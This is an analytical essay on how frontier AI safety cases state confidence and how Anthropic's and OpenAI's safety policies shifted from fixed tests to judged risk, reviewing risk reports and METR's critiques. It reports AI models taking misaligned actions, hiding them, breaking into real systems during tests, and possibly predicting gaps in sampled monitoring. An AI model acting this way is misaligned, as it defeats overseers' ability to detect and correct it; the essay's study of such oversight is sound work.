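The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a *defined use*, which covered one disease and one model of camera. A frontier model has no equivalent. People use a chatbot for tax returns, chemistry homework and thousands of other things, so nobody can list the conditions under which its benefits outweigh its risks. A change control plan would also be hard to write, since developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't.

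A developer assessing catastrophic misuse also has no equivalent of a *patient population* to test. IDx tested its product on adults with diabetes because they would use it, so the results apply to them. The people who matter most for catastrophic misuse are a few determined attackers whom no developer can enrol in a trial. Under device law, regulators also mostly weigh risks and benefits to the same patients, who can decide for themselves whether to accept them. If a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, the victims may never have used the chatbot.

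The *comparator* is missing too, though developers can partly supply one. To measure how much the model helps, they can ask one group of volunteers to plan a dangerous task with the model and another to plan it with only a search engine, then compare the plans. People disagree about whether the right baseline is a search engine, last year's model or a rival's product with weaker safeguards, and the choice can determine whether a new model appears to add any risk.

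A misuse filter is more like a medical device than the model it protects is. It has one task, experts can grade its answers, and a developer could fix the null hypothesis and pass mark in advance, as IDx did. But it would need a much larger trial. IDx's trial included 198 people with the disease, whereas demonstrating the filter's promised limit of 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The FDA could accept far weaker evidence for IDx-DR because a patient whose disease the system misses will usually have another chance to be diagnosed.

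## How confidence in a whole safety argument is stated and checked

A decision to release a general-purpose model depends on many claims at once, whereas the IDx-DR trial had to establish two numbers about one device. These claims include that the testers got the model to do its best, that the safeguards were running, and that nobody overlooked a serious kind of misuse. A safety case arranges such claims, with the evidence for them, into one argument that the system is acceptably safe. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to it in their frontier safety frameworks.

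Safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim. One published template for AI, which covers the misuse of a model for hacking, ends with "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A yes-or-no answer suits an executive who has to decide whether to release the model. But a developer could sign the claim whether they were 70% or 99.9% sure of it, and "unacceptable" depends on a risk threshold that the claim doesn't state.

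*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the missing information to a weather forecaster's reliability. If a forecaster who makes yes-or-no forecasts, such as "It will be sunny tomorrow", has been wrong one time in 20, listeners can put 95% confidence in that forecast. A forecast can also be a probability, like the misuse filter's limit of 1 in 10,000.

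A developer can have more confidence in a safety claim if it makes the claim weaker. It is hard to support a claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all. It is easier to support a claim that the chance of an attack costing more than a given number of billions is at most a given percentage. Suppose the same evidence justifies 60% confidence in the first claim and 95% in the second. The second is more informative to an executive because it puts a limit on the danger. The first resembles a duty of result, and a developer who makes it will be tempted to leave out the 60% confidence level.

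### Assurance 2.0 and the hacking case

Barrett and colleagues tested how far the missing confidence figure could be supplied. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby describe for building and assessing safety cases, to the hacking template. The template is an *inability* argument, meant to show that the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. (In other safety cases, developers accept that the model could cause harm but argue that they can control it or that it can be trusted.) The template's conclusion rests on the claims that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

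The first step is to check that the argument is sound. Assurance 2.0 aims for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if all the supporting claims are. The template may not meet this standard. If a model working as an agent inside a company could accidentally wreck the company's network, with no attacker involved, both supporting claims could be true and the conclusion false, so even full confidence in the claims would not justify the conclusion.

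Next, someone has to assign a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument, supported only by evidence or judgement. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult. Many of the claims concern future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with the model, and an outsider has little reason to trust a number that the developer's staff chose by reasoning nobody else can reproduce.

Barrett and colleagues propose adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They replaced the experts with language models so that anyone can rerun the exercise and read the reasoning. This makes the estimate easier to check, but may not make it more accurate. Language models learn from much the same text, so they can share a mistake, and rerunning them would reproduce it. Barrett and colleagues present the technique as worth further investigation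 rather than ready for use.

The method also requires a systematic search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. An obvious defeater for an inability argument is that the testers used poor prompts and a skilled attacker would get more out of the model. The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join the search with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up and how much effort it would take to resolve.

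This search is probably the most useful part. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. A team that has to explain why it is 90% sure of a claim rather than 99% has to write down its doubts.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they aren't, the chance can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false at once, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up, and 95% if the claims are always either all true or all false.

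Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. The *product* method multiplies the probabilities that the claims are true and assumes the claims are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the claims' chances of error and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the worst case and assumes nothing about how the claims are related.

| Claims needed | Confidence in each | Product | Sum of doubts |
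|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 59.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 90.4% | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 36.6% | 0% |

The first row shows Barrett and colleagues' result for a small fragment of the hacking case. To be 95% confident in the fragment, which had only seven components, developers would need 99.3% confidence in each one. They think developers would find it very hard to be that sure about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more components. For catastrophic harms, 95% would also be far too low. Ten claims would each need to be 99.999% certain to give 99.99% confidence overall.

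The 60% in the ten-claim example is the chance that the argument holds. If the argument fails, its conclusion can still be true for other reasons, so a low total doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. A developer with 60% confidence in its safety case has a 40% chance of having shown nothing. That is a good reason not to rely on the argument, but it doesn't mean there is a 40% risk of a catastrophe.

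Confidence in a whole argument also depends on its structure. Barrett and colleagues point out that their result applies to a chain in which every claim is necessary, and that several different arguments for the same claim could do better. If a developer has two independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. If half of the doubt about each comes from a test set that they share, that chance rises to about 5%. Shared weaknesses make claims more likely to fail together, which makes a chain slightly more likely to hold but removes much of the benefit of a backup argument.

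### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model. The developer tests it, finds no dangerous ability and concludes that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and that testing only confirms its safety.

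They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They also report a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Their criticism extends to the template that Barrett and colleagues used, which puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Suppose experts spent a month trying to get the model to invent a new kind of attack and failed. Somebody still has to argue that a month was long enough and that the experts were as good as the likely attackers. If the safety case doesn't contain this argument, whoever assigns a probability to the claim has to account for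 these questions too, and is guessing about several things at once.

A serious problem with calculating confidence in a whole safety argument is that the total depends on how finely the argument is divided. A crude argument with two claims at 95% confidence gets a higher total than a careful one with ten such claims, even though the extra claims only make existing doubts explicit. A regulator that asked for a single confidence figure would therefore reward developers for leaving steps out.

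The comparison with aircraft engines is weaker because engineers know which design decisions make an engine reliable, while AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a language model safe. A record of careful training is therefore weaker evidence than a record of careful engine design, but it can still help when it gives a separate reason for the same conclusion. For instance, if a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, a test in which the model shows no such knowledge is easier to believe. If the record only adds more claims that must all be true, it further lowers confidence in the whole argument, because the chances of error compound.

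### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Most developers avoid these calculations by stating the conclusion in words. This makes clear that the estimate is rough, but the reader has to guess what range the writer meant.

Psychologists have measured how badly readers can misjudge the probability a phrase is meant to convey, using reports from the UN's climate panel, which defines "very unlikely" as below 10% and "unlikely" as below 33%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities such phrases were meant to convey in sentences from a report. The answers were consistently closer to 50% than the official definitions and varied widely, partly in line with people's views on climate change. Budescu and other colleagues found the same bias towards 50% in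 a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and to one another.

If readers of AI risk reports behave similarly, a company whose risk is tiny is hurt by writing "very unlikely", because many readers will imagine a larger risk. A company whose risk is 8% benefits, because the phrase covers both 8% and one in a million. Most people would find an 8% chance of catastrophe intolerable. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by giving "extremely improbable" a number.

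### Anthropic's verdicts from October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic has published the longest series of such verdicts. The first came in October 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models the company had deployed by that summer. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a *misaligned* model, roughly one pursuing aims its developers would reject, would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

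The company's rewritten policy then made such reports a regular requirement. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes them as reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, has verdicts for four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
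| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

All four verdicts are verbal rather than numerical. The fourth is the most informative because it describes both the risk and the confidence in the estimate. In the summary below the table, Anthropic described all four risks as "low", omitting the table's distinction between "low" and "very low".

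Anthropic was most worried about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe very substantially, for example by half or more. A 50% increase would raise a likelihood of 2% to 3%. The company gave no comparable figure for how likely the sabotage was, so the 50% can't be turned into an estimate of the risk.

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's verdict that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that the risk had risen only from the second half of that verdict, because the category was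 still "very low". Without that clause, a company could report "very low" for years while the risk grew tenfold.

Verbal risk ratings are also easy to mix up. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (the document it publishes with each release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary had described the alignment risk as "low" while a later section described it as "very low". Someone who had read only the summary could not have noticed the error, because either rating would have made sense there.

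### How the August report reaches "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and explained the reasoning much more formally than before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument step by step in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic begins with the total expected harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents. It divides misalignment by whether the company already knows about it, and divides the unknown kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

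expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Eight claims then supply the values:

| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
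| 5. The company mitigates harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. The company mitigates harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately | Low |

Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is correct but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also thinks that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes the final verdict partly a matter of feeling. Without strict definitions, nobody can do the multiplication. For example, claims 3 and 6 can be combined by assuming that pervasive misalignment leads to a catastrophe whenever the company fails to stop it. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, as the climate panel's definition would allow, the risk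 is 4%.

The wording of claim 3 raises a further problem. Its four sub-claims rate pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how the company trained these models, and "unlikely" given its alignment tests. Anthropic combines these ratings into "very unlikely". This can be reasonable, because several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each piece of evidence alone would move someone from 50% to its rating. If the four pieces are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1.8%. If they all depend on one assumption, the probability could stay near 20%.

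They do share an important assumption, Claim 1, which is that models can't secretly plan or act in ways the company's monitoring would miss. If it is false, an absence of alarming evidence proves little, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail too. The report's argument therefore has something close to a single point of failure, which aviation rules forbid.

Some of the verbal confidence levels could have been stated as probabilities. The case for claim 5 relies partly on repetition, because a model that aimed to cause serious harm would have to plan or try many times, and the company would catch it at least once. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of the potentially impactful actions that models take in common coding tools. If it flags half of the bad actions it reads, it catches one in eight. The chance of at least one detection is then about 74%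 after ten independent attempts and 93% after 20. Giving these figures would define "likely" and show what it depends on. The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic concedes that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

### Why earlier verdicts changed

Two sets of incidents preceded the higher rating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security evaluations, after an outside party mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately switched off the model's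 safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic still thought that its eight claims probably supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. In the system card for two later models, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents.

Lower confidence can legitimately raise a risk estimate. In the earlier filter example, going from 99% to 95% confidence in the same claim raises the worst-case chance of failure from about 1% to about 5%. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less certain. This matters because more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, while uncertainty calls first for better evidence. The February wording for novel weapons was clearer because it named the uncertainty separately.

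Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk could not be rated "very low", because Claim 8 rates one part of it as "low" and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also questions the argument that the company would notice misbehaviour, since it found the three intrusions only in a retrospective review after similar events at OpenAI. This second objection is stronger, because the intrusions are direct evidence of how well the company notices misbehaviour.

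In the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", as Mowshowitz notes. The likely reason is a lapse in filtering disclosed in the same section. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the company didn't apply the filters that block help with biological weapons to conversations with its contractors. The February report had listed such filters among the protections for its most capable model.

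The claim that failed here, "the filters are running", is the most ordinary kind of claim at the bottom of a safety case. It required no sophisticated reasoning about unknown misalignment, and someone could have checked it by looking at the logs. A team estimating its probability would likely have written 99% or more. The total doubt about a safety case should include doubts about such routine claims, which are the easiest for an outside reviewer to resolve.

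### A "very low" risk and a survey of 16 people

METR has reviewed several of these verdicts. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its most detailed criticism concerns the February report's section on automated research and development, the only risk Anthropic had rated "very low" without a qualifier.

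That section covers the danger that a model could do research by itself and speed up progress, above all in AI, faster than anyone could control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests could no longer settle the question because Anthropic's models already did so well on them, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the survey worked.

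The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered both a 49% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so even if all 16 respondents had ticked it immediately, the survey couldn't have distinguished a very low risk from a nearly even one.

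Five participants at first answered differently from the rest when asked whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this discrepancy as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

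METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone applied strong pressure. But the procedure is biased even if everyone behaved well, because Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied high risk and not with the other 11, some of whom might also have misread the question. A developer who rechecked only the failed trials of its misuse filter would understate the filter's failure rate in the same way.

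METR also objected that the survey's title and opening line told staff it would help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level, and that the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its own controlled trials, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It thought the argument was incomplete, because a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously. It also objected that Anthropic had assumed, without much argument, that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

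The small sample was a lesser problem. If the 16 had been a random selection of staff and none had chosen a higher answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would do so would be about 17%. Surveying 1,000 people would measure opinion inside the company more precisely but would give little evidence of whether that opinion was right. METR still recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a box in which staff could write any percentage.

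METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed, so it called that evidence inadequate.

METR's grades make its criticism look milder than it is. METR defines a "critical" issue as one that makes it significantly disagree with the conclusion, and it found none. But it says it would have graded some issues as critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had been unable to supply more. Someone who reads only the grades could conclude that METR accepted Anthropic's argument, when METR had mostly replaced it with a better one.

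Months of harmless public use can't justify the decision to release a model, because they come after it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it had the survey and its internal evidence but not the track record that later persuaded METR. If the company had promised only that the risk would be very low, it apparently kept its promise, but the survey would not have been enough to meet a promise to demonstrate this before release with some stated confidence.

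Anthropic, the company under review, could also veto publication of METR's review. METR hopes to limit that power to removing sensitive information. Anthropic held the same veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August verdict for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing from either review, but readers can't know whether it would have let a harsher one be published.

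Outside evidence may also become unavailable. The August report covers Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company is less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Without public use, outsiders won't have months of experience with Model 2 to weigh against a weak internal argument.

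## How AI laboratories' policies moved from fixed conditions to judged risk

In 2023, Anthropic's policy depended on tests with pass marks fixed in advance and on a promise to stop if safety work fell behind. It later came to depend on the company's overall judgement of risk, which made verdicts such as "low" and "very low" important. OpenAI's policy has changed in a similar way.

### Anthropic's tripwires of 2023

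Anthropic built its first policy on *AI safety levels*, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level set out the safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

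Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them if their abilities advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

To get early warning of danger, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its *effective compute* (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the triggers a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model that just missed a trigger at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below that level.

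Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic required that red-teamers, experts playing the part of attackers, try to get dangerous help from it and fail. The company explicitly contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

If a test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, update the policy and carry on. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, the company could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not justify this. According to a footnote, a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

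### From pass marks to an "affirmative case"

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed the requirements it had missed. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because they couldn't predict that margin with any confidence using existing techniques.

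The list shows both the appeal of fixed conditions and their problems. Anyone can see that a test was three days late, but the delay probably harmed nobody. The margin mattered far more, but although it was a precise number, Anthropic didn't know how to measure it.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the margin and allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. Staff now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, rather than run tests specified in advance. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers.

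If staff couldn't show that the safeguards were adequate, Anthropic would still "restrict model deployment and further scaling" and, in the worst case, delete a model's weights. But the chief executive and another company officer decided whether staff had shown enough. Under a new footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

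The standard for safeguards against weapons misuse also became softer over the years:

| Version | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Expert red-teamers "fail to elicit" information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. |
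| 3.4, July 2026 | A developer "should make a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. |

The 2023 wording was less absolute than it looks, because it required only that experts not get dangerous information with a certain "frequency", which Anthropic didn't specify. The 2024 wording used the word "consistently", which allowed occasional successes, and a footnote left the threshold for passing undecided. By 2026, passing depended on the quality of an argument.

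### What version 3 promises

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had reached its own thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, required extra safeguards once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

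Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. The "strong argument" is one of the recommendations for every frontier developer. Anthropic uses these recommendations as its "north star" but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

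For two of the four dangers it lists, Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard but will not promise to. It says it "cannot make guarantees" about known kinds of chemical and biological weapons because attackers keep adapting, and it makes no promise about misaligned models because a model may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. These are good reasons not to guarantee an outcome, since no developer can honestly guarantee that its misuse filter will stop an attack nobody has invented yet. But a company could still promise to hold a model back until it has shown, with some stated confidence, that known attacks fail. On automated research, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't say that it will meet the standard, and on novel weapons it states no expectation.

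The phrase "not hard commitments" describes only the goals in Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers planned work on security, alignment and safeguards, though quotations of the phrase may suggest a wider scope. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards these goals and will try not to lower a goal merely to avoid missing it. In April it reported that it had met two of the goals, including one to launch some ambitious security research projects.

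Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes some firm duties. The company will keep its level 3 protections at least as strong as they are now. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and give at least 200 employees the full text. If its practices stop matching a published risk report, it must correct them or disclose the change. It will also pay for an outside review roughly once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Most of these duties are procedural, so Anthropic could fulfill them all and still release a model that a careful outsider would consider too dangerous. Separate compliance documents cover any further legal requirements.

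The main weakness of the new approach, which the company admits, is that it relies on good arguments instead of a detailed advance list of the tests and safeguards needed. "One actor's view" of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. The company would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually. For now, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. But if that decision relies heavily on how dangerous other developers' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report.

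### A threshold that keeps moving

Capability thresholds have also come to depend on judgement, as the one for automated AI research shows. In 2024 that threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in the best model's effective compute within one year. Anthropic estimated that this compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so the threshold represented two years' growth (35²) in one. A model that could replace one entry-level researcher would also have met the threshold.

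The July 2026 version keeps the idea of doubled progress but adds conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Alternatively, the models must be able to replace *all* of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

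Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the usual speed of progress this year, but AI researchers doubled it back to normal. This wouldn't cross the threshold, and Anthropic confirms that it intends this, since the overall trend would be steady. That is defensible if the shortage lasts. If the shortage ended, the speed of progress could double almost immediately, and the safeguards would have to be ready by then.

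Some of the changes make the policy stricter. Version 3 gives sabotage by misaligned models its own threshold, which applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. In 2025 the policy required a similar safety argument only once a model could replace that entry-level researcher. In May 2026, one change to the threshold for novel biological weapons made it easier to reach and another made it harder. The weapons' effects now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, rather than "far beyond" them, but the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, where before it had only to give a team significant help.

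### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix lists the situations in which the company promises more, all of which depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as the lead lasts. |
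| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying. |

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation. If two companies are level and one of them has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are safe, so it has no duty to delay. The omission is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do no good in that case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it is unsure whether it leads, it can honestly conclude that the first promise doesn't apply.

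### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

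Defenders of the new policy also argue that it is more honest. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, argued that a company should promise only what it can expect to keep. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, has made a similar argument. If Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals kept going, the old promise misled people. Governments might have put off regulation because they thought the leading companies would restrain themselves.

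Critics reply that the promise was useful because it bound the company before it knew how hard the promise would be to keep. If a company drops a precommitment once the difficulty becomes clear, they argue, the precommitment has done nothing. They also worry about the reasoning on competitors. If five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its own share is small, even though the combined risk is nearly 5%. Anthropic partly answers this by promising to report its absolute risk even where its own contribution is small, though reporting the risk doesn't reduce it.

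The old promise was weaker than both sides tend to assume. The board could always amend the policy, and the only real deterrent was the embarrassment of doing so in public. The exceptions had also widened, from one about a rogue state in 2023 to one about any careless competitor in 2024. Before the February 2026 rewrite, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have required the laboratory to either breach the policy or visibly amend it. The laboratory can now usually go ahead without doing either, so it avoids that embarrassment.

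Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise the company wouldn't keep, but a weaker reason to replace it with so little. A company unwilling to stop indefinitely might still be able to promise a delay of fixed length, or a pause until outsiders have read the risk report.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down nine months later. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights.

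News reports differ on what else stopped. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), the company also postponed some product launches. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Models already on sale stayed available.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the policy required any of this. The July version requires a delay only in the first two situations in the table, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that no safety incident prompted the decision. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, "even if not required by the RSP".

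The company's defenders can say that it paused without being forced to, which is more than many critics expected. But the pause promised in 2023 had a stated trigger and would end when specified safeguards were in place. This one began when management chose and, according to Nolan, may continue if management isn't satisfied by January. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ending it early would break a promise. The pause is also weak evidence of what the company would do if stopping were expensive, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

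Amodei writes that the risks of AI can never be "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small", though he doesn't say how small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts such optimism more than he argues for it.

One part of the announcement brings back a fixed condition. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Fourteen days may be too short to discover much, but anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited.

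### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, was if anything more mechanical than Anthropic's policy. Staff used judgement to score each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, but fixed rules then determined what OpenAI could do with the model. OpenAI could release it only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

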